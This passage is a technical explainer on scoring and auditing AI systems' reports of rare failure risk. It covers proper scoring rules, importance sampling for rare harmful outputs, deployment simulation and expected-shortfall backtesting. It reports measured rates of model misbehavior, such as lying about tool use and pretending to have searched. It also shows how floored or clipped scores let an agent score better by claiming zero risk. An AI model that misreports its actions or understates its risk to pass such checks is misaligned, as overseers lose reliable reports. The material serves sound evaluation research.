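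*Forecaster's Dilemma* demonstrates the problem for full distributions with a simulation of 10,000 outcomes. Each outcome is normally distributed around a mean that changes from case to case. One forecaster knows the mean and reports the correct distribution. Another knows only the long-run distribution. An extremist knows the mean but adds 2.5 to it every time. Their average penalties under the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) are:

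| Forecaster | CRPS, all cases | CRPS, only the highest 5% of outcomes | Threshold-weighted CRPS, all cases |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct distribution | 0.46 | 0.96 | 0.018 |
| Long-run distribution | 0.57 | 1.48 | 0.019 |
| Extremist | 2.05 | 0.79 | 0.575 |

The extremist scores much worse over all cases but scores better when the auditor keeps only the cases with the highest outcomes. This reversal disappears when outcomes are highly predictable, because correct forecasts are then already high before a high outcome occurs. Rare AI failures are probably closer to the unpredictable case.

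The threshold-weighted CRPS is a valid repair, because it still penalizes the extremist's false alarms. An auditor can also avoid rewarding exaggeration by selecting cases based on the report instead of the outcome, for example by checking every task for which the agent gave a failure probability above 1%.

Weighting restores the correct order, but it doesn't add evidence about the tail. In the table, the weighted penalties of the correct and long-run forecasts differ by only 0.001. *Forecaster's Dilemma* also tests how often different scores correctly prefer a normal distribution to a heavier-tailed alternative when the data are normal. With about five observations expected in the tail, the ordinary log score generally did at least as well as the weighted scores, and much better for the most extreme thresholds. The Neyman–Pearson lemma explains this result. When one of two candidate distributions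 is the true one, the most powerful test compares their likelihoods over all the data, as the log score does. A weighted score is still useful because it measures performance on the losses that matter to the auditor, even if it takes longer to give a clear answer.

For yes/no events, MacKay describes a proper score that treats failures and successes differently without distorting the report. Written as a penalty, with y equal to 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, it is

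q − y ln q.

The expected penalty for reporting probability q when the true probability is p is q − p ln q, which is lowest at q = p. In MacKay's earthquake example, the correct forecast is usually below one in a million. A forecaster who reports one in ten instead gives up about a tenth of the usual payment. If an earthquake then happens, that forecaster loses a further 2.3 (ln 10), compared with at least 13.8 for someone who had stayed below one in a million.

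This makes the penalty for a false alarm easy to understand and keeps it finite even for a forecaster who was certain of disaster. For small probabilities, though, the score is almost the same as the log score, because −ln(1 − q) is then close to q. In the tenfold example, both scores give an excess penalty of 0.0014 and require 10,800 trials.

### Zero reports, floors and clipping

The Brier and log scores treat reports of zero differently. Serafini and colleagues point out that when the true probability is below one half, a forecast of zero gets a better expected Brier score than any forecast more than twice the true probability. If the risk of failure is 0.001, claiming that failure is impossible scores better than reporting 0.0021. *The problem with the Brier score* objects to this, giving an example in which the true probability is 1 in 10 and a forecast of zero scores better than a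 forecast of 1 in 4. The paper argues that people intuitively judge such errors by ratios, and that the problem becomes more striking for rarer events.

The log score gives an infinite penalty when a failure follows a report of zero. This strongly deters reports of zero, but a single infinite penalty makes the average penalty infinite and can break a training run. Programmers therefore often cap the penalty, and the details of the cap matter.

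One method puts a floor under the probability the reporter gave to whatever happened. With a floor of 0.001, the penalty for a failure is −ln q or −ln 0.001, whichever is smaller. *ALPHABET* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a paper on training language models to forecast events, proves that this score is not proper. If the true failure probability is below the floor, an honest report and a report of zero get the same penalty after a failure. When there is no failure, only the honest report gets a penalty, a small one. Reporting zero therefore scores better on average. The paper's main experiments use the Brier score, which needs no floor.

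An agent can also improve its expected score by reporting zero when its true failure probability, p, is somewhat above the floor of 0.001. Reporting zero instead of p lowers the expected penalty by about p on the trials without a failure and raises it by p ln(p/0.001) on the trials with one. The reduction exceeds the increase whenever p is below about 0.0027, which is the floor multiplied by e. So an agent with a true failure probability of 0.001, or even 0.0025, gets a better expected score by claiming that it can't fail.

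Another method is to clip the report itself, so that the auditor treats any q below 0.001 as 0.001 whether or not a failure happens. This score is still proper, because no false report has a better expected score than the truth. But it isn't strictly proper, because every report from 0.001 down to zero gets the same penalty. The score therefore gives a reporter no reason to distinguish a risk of 1 in 1,000 from a risk of 1 in a million, which over a million tasks is the difference between about 1,000 failures and about one. Training a model on clipped reports doesn't reward it for learning the distinction either.

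Parulekar and Liu show how to keep the penalty finite without losing strict propriety. Any smooth proper score for a yes/no event corresponds to a weight function, which determines how much an error costs at each probability t. They use weights of the form 1/(t + ε)^k, where ε is a small positive number that keeps the weight finite at zero. Setting k = 1 gives a slightly modified version of MacKay's score:

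q − (y + ε) ln(q + ε).

The expected penalty changes with q at the rate (q − p)/(q + ε), so it is lowest at q = p, even when p is far below ε. With ε = 0.0001 and a true probability of 0.001, reporting zero raises the expected penalty by 0.0016, whereas it lowers the penalty by 0.0010 under the floored log score. The auditor should choose an ε well below the risks of interest, because for risks much smaller than ε the weight is nearly constant and the score behaves like the Brier score.

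The power k determines how heavily the score penalizes underestimates relative to overestimates. At k = 1.5, it penalizes overestimating and underestimating by the same factor about equally, while at k = 2, it penalizes underestimating more. Parulekar and Liu found that the choice of k changed the ranking of the two leading estimation methods. At 1.5, the less biased method scored better on two of three small models and roughly tied on the other. At 2, a method that tends to overestimate scored better. An auditor who cares most about missed dangers may want the larger power, but should choose it before seeing the results.

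Errors in recording outcomes can make clipped reports look better than honest ones. Suppose graders record the wrong outcome in 1% of cases, whether or not a failure occurred. If the true probability of failure is 0.001, they will record failures at a rate of about 0.011. If it is one in a million, the rate will be about 0.010. Under any proper score applied to these records, a reporter scores best on average by predicting the recorded rate, which is about 1% for both risks.

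Paleka and colleagues analyze the log score when true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. If 1% of questions are resolved wrongly, a forecaster who knows every true probability improves its score by raising any report below about 2% to 2% and lowering any report above 98% to 98%. They cite an automated system that resolved 1–5% of questions wrongly. At such rates, grading errors would outnumber real failures for any risk near 1 in 1,000.

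### Tail properties that scores can't identify

More data would eventually separate 0.001 from 0.0001, but Brehmer and Strokorb prove that scoring some properties of the extreme tail has a limit that more data can't remove. They study properties for which a mixture of two distributions always has the larger of the two distributions' values, such as the worst possible loss or how slowly a heavy tail decays. If the chance of a loss above x falls like 1/x² under one belief and like 1/x³ under another, any mixture of the two eventually falls like 1/x², the slower rate.

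None of these properties has a strictly consistent scoring function, for the same reason that the worst loss has none. The correct answer jumps as soon as the worse distribution gets any weight, while expected penalties change only gradually. Expected shortfall (ES) also lacks such a score on its own, but has one when it is reported together with the quantile. Brehmer and Strokorb show that no finite number of additional reports does the same for these properties, provided that each report is elicitable and changes continuously as beliefs shift from one distribution to another, and that the reports can vary independently over at least some range.

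The proof begins by assuming that someone could calculate the worst loss from k such reports. If two beliefs differ in only one report, mixing them moves that report smoothly between its two values and leaves the others fixed, but the mixture's worst loss is always the larger of the two beliefs' worst losses. The calculated worst loss therefore can't depend on that report within the range. Repeating the argument for each report shows that the worst loss is constant over a whole block of possible reports. Mixing in a tiny amount of any other belief, however catastrophic, barely moves the reports, so they stay inside the block and the worst loss can't change. No belief can therefore have a worst loss above that constant, which is impossible if losses have no fixed ceiling.

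Asking for the full distribution doesn't solve the problem either, even though the answer includes the worst loss. Brehmer and Strokorb show that if a forecaster mixes a share λ of another distribution into the true one, the expected penalty rises by at most λ/(1 − λ) times a fixed amount, provided the expected scores are finite. That amount is the extra penalty for forecasting the original distribution when outcomes follow the other one. A small enough λ makes the increase arbitrarily small, even though the forecast's worst loss can still be enormously different from the true one.

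Suppose the true distribution in the engineer's table also includes a one-in-a-million chance of a $20 billion catastrophe. This raises the mean loss from $1,137.50 to about $21,000, and ES at 99% from $100,250 to about $2.1 million. An honest forecaster's expected CRPS is about $21,000, and leaving out the catastrophe raises it by only about two cents. Weighting the score toward losses above $10,000 doesn't help, because almost all of those two cents already come from losses above $200,000.

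Allen, Koh and colleagues (2025) show in *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* that the result also holds when an auditor uses a whole class of scores together. They propose testing tail calibration separately.

The theorem doesn't rule out scoring less extreme quantities. Brehmer and Strokorb note that people often want the extreme properties only as a step toward estimating a high quantile or expected shortfall, which have better scoring properties. For AI harms, an auditor can ask for the probability of a loss above $1 billion, or whatever amount would change the decision, instead of asking "what is the worst that could happen?" That probability can be scored with a strictly proper score, but if it is one in a million, exposing a tenfold understatement would still take more than ten million trials.

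## Obtaining outcomes to score against when harm is rare

Scoring a report of tail risk requires outcomes, but a rare harm may not occur in any test run. If a system fails with probability p on each of n independent runs, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. That chance is 5% when p is about 3/n, so n runs without a failure give a 95% upper bound of about 3/n on p. After 1,000 runs without a failure, the bound is about 0.3%. Lowering it to 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 runs without a failure.

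Running each test question once misses most rare failures. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave 313 harmful requests to five open models trained to refuse them. When the models always chose the most likely next word, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B each responded harmfully to 1.6% of the requests. With 10,000 random answers per request, Llama gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them and Qwen to 64%. The sampling took more than 15 million answers across the five models and still couldn't measure risks much below 1 in 10,000.

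### Sampling from a model that fails more often

Importance sampling gets more information from each run. The auditor draws answers from a proposal model, an altered version of the target model that is more likely to cause harm, and then corrects for the alteration. Let P(x) be the probability that the target gives answer x, let G(x) be the probability that the proposal gives it, and let h(x) be 1 if the answer is harmful and 0 otherwise. The estimate from k answers is

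p̂ = (1/k) × Σ h(xᵢ) P(xᵢ)/G(xᵢ).

The ratio P/G is the answer's weight. An answer that the proposal gives 200 times as often as the target counts as 1/200 of a failure. The expected value of each term is

Σ G(x) × h(x) P(x)/G(x) = Σ P(x) h(x),

which is the target's failure probability, so the estimate is unbiased. The proposal must be able to give every harmful answer that the target can give.

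Suppose the target fails with probability 0.001, and the proposal makes every harmful answer 200 times as likely. The proposal then fails in 20% of runs, and each failure has a weight of 0.005. The variance of a single run's result falls from about 0.001 to 0.000004, so one run of the proposal is as informative as 250 runs of the target.

Real weights are less even. Suppose the target can fail in two ways, each with probability 0.0005, and the proposal samples the first with probability 0.2 but the second with probability only 0.000005. In 99.5% of audits with 1,000 runs, the auditor never sees the second kind of failure and gets an estimate of about 0.0005, half the true value. In nearly all the other audits, a single failure with a weight of 100 raises the estimate to about 0.1. The average over many audits is still 0.001, but almost no individual audit gives an estimate close to that.

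*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) calls this problem under-coverage. It is especially hard to avoid with language models because an answer's weight is the product of its tokens' weights. If the two models' probabilities differ by 1% in the same direction on each of 500 tokens, the answer's weight changes by a factor of about 145.

Angell and colleagues report that their method matched the estimates from plain sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and that 500 samples were enough for probabilities near 1 in 10,000. The evidence is weaker at the lowest rates. If the true rate is 1 in 10,000, the 10,000 plain samples used for comparison contain one harmful answer on average and none 37% of the time. The comparison left out requests with no harmful answers in the plain sample, so at this rate the remaining plain estimates are about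 60% too high on average.

Yang and colleagues tested more than 300 much rarer events, some as rare as 1 in a billion, whose probabilities they could establish independently. In the settings that were easiest to verify, their method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as plain sampling for events rarer than 1 in 10 million, counting the work of building the proposal. With GPT-2, a small older model, and 128 samples per estimate, the 95th-percentile error averaged a factor of about 16. That is precise enough to distinguish 1 in 10 million from 1 in 1,000, but one such estimate couldn't reliably expose a tenfold understatement.

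These methods require access to the target's internals or at least its token probabilities, which outside auditors of commercial models often lack. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that samples only from the target, so it needs no separate proposal model. The method repeatedly moves the sampling budget toward partial answers that look more likely to end in the rare event. But it estimates that likelihood from the model's internal representations, so auditors without access to them can't use it either.

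Evaluators can also choose more carefully which questions to sample. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) concentrates its tests on the regions of the question distribution where a model is prone to fail. For models with failure rates between 0.1% and 0.01%, it reports relative standard errors of about 1%, which would take 10 million to 100 million runs with plain sampling. It finds that failure rates can differ by a factor of up to 2.4 among models with accuracy above 99.9%.

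### From tested questions to untested ones

An accurate risk estimate for one question may not apply to a slightly different one. Angell and colleagues had another AI model reword 309 of the harmful requests 25 times each, without trying to make them more effective. For one request, Phi-4's estimated probability of a harmful answer was about 1 in a million with the original wording and 19% with the riskiest rewording. When the researchers drew plain samples for the riskiest rewordings, harmful answers did appear sooner. An auditor therefore has to specify which inputs a risk report covers before producing outcomes to score it against.

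*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) extrapolates from a small test set of questions to a much larger set from the same source. Jones and colleagues first measure each question's elicitation probability, the chance that a random answer to it shows the unwanted behavior. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one question in n reaches. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, suggests that −log(−log Q(n)) should rise roughly linearly with log n. They fit this line to the ten riskiest questions in the test set and extend it to larger n.

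On this line, the logarithm of Q(n) moves toward zero by the same proportion each time n grows tenfold. Suppose the riskiest question in 100 has an elicitation probability of 1 in a million, and the riskiest in 1,000 has a probability of 1 in 10,000. As powers of ten, the exponent has shrunk by a third, from −6 to −4. Shrinking it by another third gives about 0.2% for the riskiest question in 10,000, and a further third gives 1.7% for the riskiest in 100,000.

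In tests on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, 72% of these forecasts for the riskiest question were within a factor of ten of the truth. For misuse forecasts that extrapolated from 900 questions to 90,000, 86% were. But the average error over all settings was 1.7 powers of ten, or about 50-fold. For the average to be that high, the 28% of forecasts outside the factor of ten must have missed by at least 3.5 powers of ten on average. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the questions.

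Most of these tests measured the probability of one fixed harmful answer, which takes little compute. A smaller test that repeatedly sampled whole answers had an average error of only 0.17 orders of magnitude. None of the tests changed the source of the questions, although real attackers adapt to the model. The largest extrapolation was three orders of magnitude.

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for auditors who can only send prompts and read answers. The method splits one rare event into several more common ones. The auditor tries 1,000 prompts, keeps the 10% that produce the most severe answers, and varies those to get new prompts whose answers are at least as severe. After several rounds, the auditor multiplies the shares from each round to estimate the probability of the rare event.

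For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at medium reasoning effort, severity was measured by answer length, with a target of 6,000 tokens. The first three rounds had thresholds of 492, 1,022 and 2,243 tokens, and a tenth of the answers in each round passed that round's threshold. In the last set, 23.3% of answers reached 6,000 tokens, so the estimated chance of an answer that long was 0.1³ × 0.233, or about 1 in 4,300. This took 3,700 evaluations. Plain sampling with the same number would have found fewer than one such answer on average. For GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning effort, the estimated chance of an answer reaching 20,000 tokens was 1.3%.

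This study used artificial strings of tokens from a smaller model's vocabulary as prompts. Using a different vocabulary changed some estimates by up to a factor of 100. For one Nemotron model, the chance of an overlong answer was 54.5% with its own vocabulary and 0.93% with another model's. Eshra and colleagues therefore describe the results as controlled reference measures, not estimates of how often the behavior occurs in deployment. The method also needs a severity measure with intermediate values, such as answer length. It is hard to define one for how close an agent came to deleting a database.

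### Simulating a deployment

The most direct way to get realistic inputs is to reuse real ones. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes how OpenAI does this. OpenAI takes conversations that users had with an earlier model, removes everything after a randomly chosen user message, and has the new model write the next answer. An AI grader then checks each answer for known kinds of misbehavior, and the share of answers it flags is the forecast for the new model. After release, the same grader checks real conversations with the new model.

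The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four GPT-5-series deployments, including about 700,000 from GPT-5.4. The main test covered 20 kinds of misbehavior by GPT-5.4. The team registered forecasts before release, improved the simulation after release, and then froze new forecasts before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The main results use these later forecasts.

| Misbehavior | Forecast per 100,000 answers | Actual per 100,000 answers |
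| --- | --- | --- |
| Lying about tools | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Fabricated facts | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Harassment | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Self-harm | 5.5 | 3.7 |
| Extremism | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Calculator hacking | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Calculator hacking means using a web browser tool as a calculator while pretending to have run a search. Across all 20 kinds, the paper's rates imply a median error of about a factor of 1.5, in line with the figure in OpenAI's shorter summary of the work, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). According to that summary, the largest errors can be roughly ten times larger. In the paper, the largest error for GPT-5.4 was a factor of 21, for calculator hacking. The nine largest errors were all underestimates, which matters for using the simulation to score risk reports.

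Williams and colleagues traced most of the large errors to differences between the simulated and real environments rather than to changes in what users asked. They estimate that with a perfect copy of the environment, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

On the log score, the simulation did better than a forecast that rates would not change from GPT-5.2 on 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehavior, but not on average. It was more useful when rates did change, with the smaller error on eight of the 11 kinds whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The average score depended heavily on common misbehavior. The difference between the two forecasts on fabricated facts counted about 70 times as much as the difference on extremism.

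The simulation can't measure misbehavior rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages, according to OpenAI's summary. The paper sets a higher threshold, 0.00286% or about 1 in 35,000, for discovering new kinds of misbehavior in the real conversations. At that rate, 700,000 conversations contain 20 cases on average, so the audit very likely includes at least the ten it is assumed to need. A catastrophe that happens once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million. To catch such events, Williams and colleagues suggest sampling risky conversations more often and correcting for the oversampling afterward, which is importance sampling applied to the inputs.

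### Scoring a report against an estimate

An auditor can use some of these estimates in place of outcomes without changing what an honest reporter should say. Let S(q, 1) be the penalty for reporting probability q when the failure happens, and S(q, 0) the penalty when it doesn't. Because Y is always 0 or 1, any score for a yes/no event can take the form

S(q, Y) = Y × S(q, 1) + (1 − Y) × S(q, 0).

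The penalty is linear in the outcome Y. If the auditor replaces Y with an estimate p̂, the expected penalty therefore depends only on the expected value of p̂. When that value is the true probability p, every report has the same expected penalty as it would against real outcomes, so an honest report still minimizes it. This works even if p̂ is sometimes greater than 1, as importance-sampling estimates can be. The reporter must not know p̂ in advance, or it could repeat p̂ as its report.

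For the Brier score, the auditor can also use the penalty (q − p̂)², which differs from the linear version only by a term that doesn't depend on q. *Proper Proxy Scoring Rules* (Witkowski, Atanasov and colleagues, 2017) proves that this penalty is strictly proper exactly when the estimate is unbiased, so individual estimates don't have to be close to the truth.

A less noisy estimate also makes the score more informative. The difference between two reports' penalties is linear in the outcome, so its variance falls by the same factor as the outcome's variance. Under the log score, showing that a report of 0.0001 is too low when the truth is 0.001 took about 10,800 plain trials. About 43 runs with the ideal proposal model would be enough, because each is 250 times as informative.

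The joint score for a quantile and expected shortfall (ES) works in a similar way. An auditor who observes a loss L in a run of the proposal, with weight w = P/G, can use the penalty

[v + w(L − v)+/(1 − α)]/e + log e − 1.

The weight w gives w(L − v)+ the same expected value under the proposal as (L − v)+ has under the target. Each pair of reports therefore keeps its original expected penalty, and the true pair is still best. In the engineer's table, the target deletes the database in 0.5% of runs. An honest reporter at α = 0.99 receives a penalty of about 210 in those runs and 10.5 in all the others. If a proposal raises the deletion rate to 50% and each deletion has a weight of 0.01, the penalty is 12.5 in runs with a deletion and 10.5 in the rest. The average penalty is 11.5 in both cases, but it varies far less under the proposal.

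The auditor must score the reports against the loss from each run and then average the penalties. If the auditor averaged the losses first and scored the reports against that average, the best report for both the quantile and ES would be close to the mean loss of $1,137.50. A yes/no score avoids this problem because it is linear in the outcome, whereas (L − v)+ has a kink at v.

If reports are scored against a biased estimate, the best report is the estimate's expected value, not the true rate. If an auditor had scored a report on calculator hacking against OpenAI's simulation, the best answer would have been 1.7 per 100,000, and reporting the true rate of 35.2 would have scored worse. Parulekar and Liu found that some methods that are unbiased in principle often returned zero for the rarest events, because they never found an input that triggered the event. Another method avoided zeros but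 tended to overestimate, because it treated related parts of a model's internal state as independent.

Auditors can bias an estimate by capping its largest weights. In the example with two kinds of failure, capping all weights at 10 would prevent the occasional estimate of 0.1, but it would lower the expected estimate from 0.001 to 0.00055. Measuring error as a ratio between the report and the estimate also distorts the incentive, because the best report would then be about 0.0005, the estimate that nearly every audit produces. Even with a proper score and uncapped weights, a reporter who says 0.0005 scores better than an honest one in 99.5% of these audits and much worse in the rest. An auditor should therefore check that a few large weights don't dominate the estimate before relying on a single audit.

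Extrapolations like those of Jones and colleagues are forecasts, and their errors may not average out to zero. The same is true of other forecasters' opinions. Witkowski and colleagues scored people's geopolitical forecasts against an adjusted average of the crowd's forecasts. The resulting scores predicted who would be accurate almost as well as scores based on real outcomes did. They acknowledge that such averages are slightly biased in practice. The bias could be much larger if the crowd consists of AI systems that all overlook the same rare harm.

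### Errors by the judge

All these methods need a judge, human or automated, to decide whether an answer is harmful. A proper score rewards predicting the rate the judge records, so even a very accurate judge can distort reports of rare harms. Suppose the true rate of harm is 1 in 100,000, and an AI judge catches every case but also flags 1 in 1,000 harmless answers. The report that scores best is then about 1 in 1,000, roughly 100 times the true rate.

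Importance sampling doesn't correct the judge's errors, because it estimates how often the judge would flag the target's answers, not how often those answers are harmful. Using the same judge before and after release can also make forecasts look more accurate than they are. Suppose a simulation produces 1 harmful answer per 100,000, the real rate after release is 10 per 100,000, and the judge adds 10 false alarms per 100,000 to each. The recorded rates are 11 and 20, so a tenfold error looks less than twofold.

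If the auditor knows the judge's error rates, a correction is possible. Liu and Chen (2018), in *Surrogate Scoring Rules and a Uniform Dominant Truth Serum*, adapt a method that machine learning researchers use for training on unreliable labels. Let a be the chance that the judge flags a harmless answer, b the chance that it misses a harmful one, and Z its verdict, 1 or 0. The auditor scores the report against

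(Z − a)/(1 − a − b).

For a harmful answer, Z has an expected value of 1 − b, so the corrected outcome has an expected value of 1. For a harmless answer, Z has an expected value of a, so the corrected outcome has an expected value of 0. The corrected outcome is therefore unbiased, and because the score is linear in the outcome, honesty is optimal again. This requires a + b to be below 1, and the noise grows as the sum approaches 1.

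When harm is rare, the correction requires much more data. In the example, the corrected outcome has about 100 times the variance of a perfect judge's verdict, so comparing two reports takes about 100 times as many trials. The auditor must also know the false alarm rate very precisely. If the auditor thinks it is 0.0009 when it is 0.001, the error of 0.0001 is ten times the rate of harm. Measuring the false alarm rate with a standard error of one in a million, a tenth of the rate of harm, would take about a billion answers that the auditor already knows to be harmless.

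Having people check only the flagged answers takes much less work. In a million answers, the judge flags about 1,010, and reviewers can pick out the ten that are harmful. If the judge might miss some harms, reviewers can also read a random 1 in 100 of the unflagged answers and count each harm they find there as 100. The total is an unbiased estimate of the number of harmful answers if the reviewers are always right. That condition is demanding. Angell and colleagues warn that a sufficiently capable misaligned system could cause harm that evades detection, and neither weighting nor correction can account for harm that nobody recognizes.

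## Testing whether tail reports are calibrated

An auditor who has collected outcomes can test whether a system's reports are consistent with them, or whether one system's reports are better than another's. A system can pass the first test and do poorly on the second, because one that always reports the long-run average risk can be consistent with the outcomes without distinguishing risky tasks from safe ones. Most methods for testing ES reports come from finance, where banks compare risk reports with later losses and call this backtesting.

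### Two checks on a reported pair

Suppose a system reports a quantile v and an expected shortfall (ES) e. If both are right and losses have a smooth distribution, losses above v should occur at the rate 1 − α, and

e − v − (L − v)+/(1 − α)

should average zero. The second check is the reported ES minus Z, the quantity from the reserve formula. Nolde and Ziegel use this pair of checks, with the sign of the second reversed, as a common framework for many existing backtests.

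As an example, take 100 runs at α = 0.9. Ten of them lose 110, 110, 120, 120, 140, 140, 160, 180, 200 and 220. Five lose 90, and the rest lose less than 80. The worst ten average 150, so a system that reported (100, 150) before every run was right. Different reports would have fared as follows:

| Reported pair | Losses above v (10 expected) | Average of second check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| (100, 150) | 10 | 0 |
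| (100, 120) | 10 | −30 |
| (140, 150) | 4 | −10 |
| (80, 150) | 15 | −5 |
| (140, 160) | 4 | 0 |

In the second row, the check gives the exact amount of the understatement. In the third and fourth rows, the reported ES is correct but looks too low because the quantile is wrong. In the last row, an ES that is too high looks correct for the same reason.

The second check has expected value e − H(v), and the reserve cost H(v) is never below the true ES. A negative expected value can therefore come from a reported ES that is too low or from a wrong quantile. But if the expected value is zero or positive, the reported ES is not too low, even if the reported quantile is wrong.

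The first check needs enough data to catch a wrong quantile. If v were right, 100 runs would produce four or fewer exceedances about 2% of the time, so the auditor would probably notice that the quantile of 140 is wrong. They would produce fifteen or more about 7% of the time, so the quantile of 80 could easily pass.

Point masses change the first check. In the engineer's table, the correct 99% quantile is $500, but only 0.5% of losses exceed it. The auditor should therefore test whether losses exceed $500 at most 1% of the time and are $500 or more at least 1% of the time. The second check still has an expected value of exactly zero when the report is correct, but it is noisy. In 1,000 runs, the auditor expects five deletions, and one more or one fewer moves the average by $19,950. The standard error is about $44,500, compared with an ES of $100,250.

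Both checks can also pass when the reports are wrong for every task. Suppose half the tasks are risky and half are safe, and the system reports the same quantile for all of them. If losses exceed it in 2% of the risky tasks and none of the safe ones, the overall rate is the correct 1%. To catch this, the auditor can multiply each result by something known before the run, such as a 1 for risky tasks and a 0 for safe ones, and test the average of the product. Nolde and Ziegel call these multipliers test functions, and warn that the choice of them matters. With one set they tried, the test for the 99% quantile rejected every forecasting method, including the one based on the true process.

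### The dispute over backtesting expected shortfall

After Gneiting showed that ES is not elicitable, many people in finance concluded that nobody could backtest it. In 2013 the Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, proposed basing capital requirements on ES but kept the quantile as the measure to backtest. Critics took this as a sign that ES was flawed.

Acerbi and Szekely (2014), in *Backtesting Expected Shortfall*, rejected the belief that expected shortfall can't be backtested because it isn't elicitable, and presented three backtests. They pointed out that variance isn't elicitable either, and that regulators backtest quantiles by counting exceedances, which doesn't use a scoring function. They argued that elicitability helps people choose between models but has nothing to do with testing one, so it is irrelevant to the choice of a regulatory risk measure.

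Their second test sums L/e over all losses above v and divides by the expected number of such losses. If the reports are right, this ratio averages 1. With 250 days of data and α = 0.975, a ratio above about 1.7 is significant at the 5% level for most tail shapes they tried. In one simulation, true losses were 34% larger than a nearly normal model implied. The test rejected the model 97% of the time, compared with 94% for the standard test of the 99% quantile.

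The test did much worse when only the shape of the tail was wrong. In another simulation, the losses had the variance that the model implied but much heavier tails, so the true ES was 23% higher than reported. The test rejected the model only 12% of the time, while the paper's third test, which uses the full reported distribution, rejected it 49% of the time. For rare AI harms, errors in the shape of the tail are a serious concern because ordinary outcomes don't expose them.

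This second test also depends on the reported quantile. In the 100-run example, a report of (140, 141) understates ES, but the ratio is only 0.54, because the high quantile removes six losses from the sum.

Fissler, Ziegel and Gneiting (2015), in *Expected Shortfall is jointly elicitable with Value at Risk*, agreed that elicitability isn't needed to test whether reports are correct, but objected that such a test doesn't tell a regulator what to do next. A bank whose model fails has to fall back on a standard method, which might fail the same test and could even be worse than the bank's own model. A model that passes may still be wrong, because there may be too little data to detect the error.

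They proposed comparative backtests instead. The regulator calculates a joint score for the bank's reports and another for the standard method's reports over the same days, then divides the average difference by its standard error. The bank's model passes if it is significantly better, fails if it is significantly worse, and needs further investigation if the result is in between. This reverses the burden of proof, because the bank has to show that its model beats the standard one, much as a drug company has to show that a new drug works. Kou and Peng also note that backtests based on elicitability need a benchmark model. A company could similarly require an AI agent's risk reports to score better than the loss figures from past deployments.

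A simulation by Fissler and colleagues shows how the ordinary and comparative tests differ. Each day's return is normally distributed around a mean that changes daily. One forecasting method uses that day's mean, and the other uses only the long-run distribution. When the bank used the better method, the ordinary ES test passed it in 94% of 250-day samples, and the comparative test passed it in 87%. When the bank used the cruder method and the better one was the standard, the ordinary test still passed the bank's model. The long-run distribution is correct on average, so an ordinary test has little basis for rejecting it.

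Nolde and Ziegel see a use for both kinds of test, but the results can conflict. In their analysis of 10,920 days of the NASDAQ share index, one of the six methods failed the stricter of two calibration tests for the quantile and ES (p = 0.015), yet it had the best average penalty under one joint score and the second best under another. In their simulations, rankings became reasonably stable only with at least 1,000 outcomes.

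An auditor can therefore check ES reports without a score for ES, but the check doesn't reliably reward honesty. All reports that pass a pass/fail test get the same result, so a bank that wants to hold less capital will look for the lowest report that still passes. Nolde and Ziegel give this as a drawback of ordinary backtests. An incentive for honesty requires the joint score, and paying the reporter according to the size of the test result doesn't solve the problem. For example, the square of the second moment check is the squared error between e and Z, which the reporter can reduce to zero by reporting an absurdly high quantile.

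### Testing while the outcomes arrive

Most backtests assume the auditor fixes the number of outcomes in advance, so an auditor who checks after every task and stops at the first bad result will raise too many false alarms. Wang, Wang and Ziegel (2022), in *E-backtesting*, compared seven earlier tests of expected shortfall (ES). All seven relied on assumptions about how losses behave, and six required a fixed sample size.

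Their own method treats the test as a series of bets against the reporter. After each run, the auditor calculates

X = (L − v)+ / [(1 − α)(e − v)],

which is the loss above the quantile relative to what the report implied. A later version of the paper, Wang, Wang and Ziegel (2025), proves that X averages at most 1 if the quantile is right and the ES is not too low. If the ES is too low, X averages more than 1, even if the quantile is wrong.

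The auditor starts with an imaginary dollar and bets a share λ of the current capital on each run, which multiplies the capital by 1 − λ + λX. If the reports are accurate, the capital doesn't grow on average, and its chance of ever reaching $10 is at most 10%. This limit holds however often the auditor checks the capital. Wang and colleagues suggest treating $2 and $5 as early warnings, with false alarm limits of 50% and 20%.

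Suppose the engineer's agent estimates that it deletes the database in 0.1% of runs, but the true rate is 0.5%. It reports the correct quantile of $500 but an ES of $20,450 instead of $100,250. X is then 1,000 after a deletion and zero otherwise. If the auditor bets 0.4% of the capital on each run, the capital shrinks by 0.4% after a run without a deletion and grows about fivefold after a deletion. The expected number of deletions in 600 runs is three, which would bring the capital to about $11.

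A bet of 0.4% is best for an auditor who knows the true rate. In practice, an auditor has to set the bets from past data and will usually need more runs. Oestmann and Dickhaus (2026), in *On E-Backtesting*, derive approximate minimum sample sizes by treating each bet as a yes/no outcome, as in this example.

The method encourages caution more than accuracy. Raising the reported ES always lowers X, so an agent that reports an ES of a trillion dollars for every task will never fail the test. This suits bank regulators, who worry mainly about understated risk, but is less suitable for a company that uses the reports to decide which tasks to delegate.

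A wrong quantile can also trigger a false alarm here. In the 100-run example, the report (140, 150) has the correct ES, but X averages 2, as if the loss above the quantile were twice what the system had reported.

A simpler test of ES reports needs no quantile. It counts the losses above e, which should occur in no more than 1 − α of runs, but it misses reports that are wrong about severity. For example, the agent that reports $20,450 would pass, because losses exceed that amount in only 0.5% of runs. *Multinomial VaR Backtests* (2016) instead tests ES indirectly, by testing several quantiles at once.

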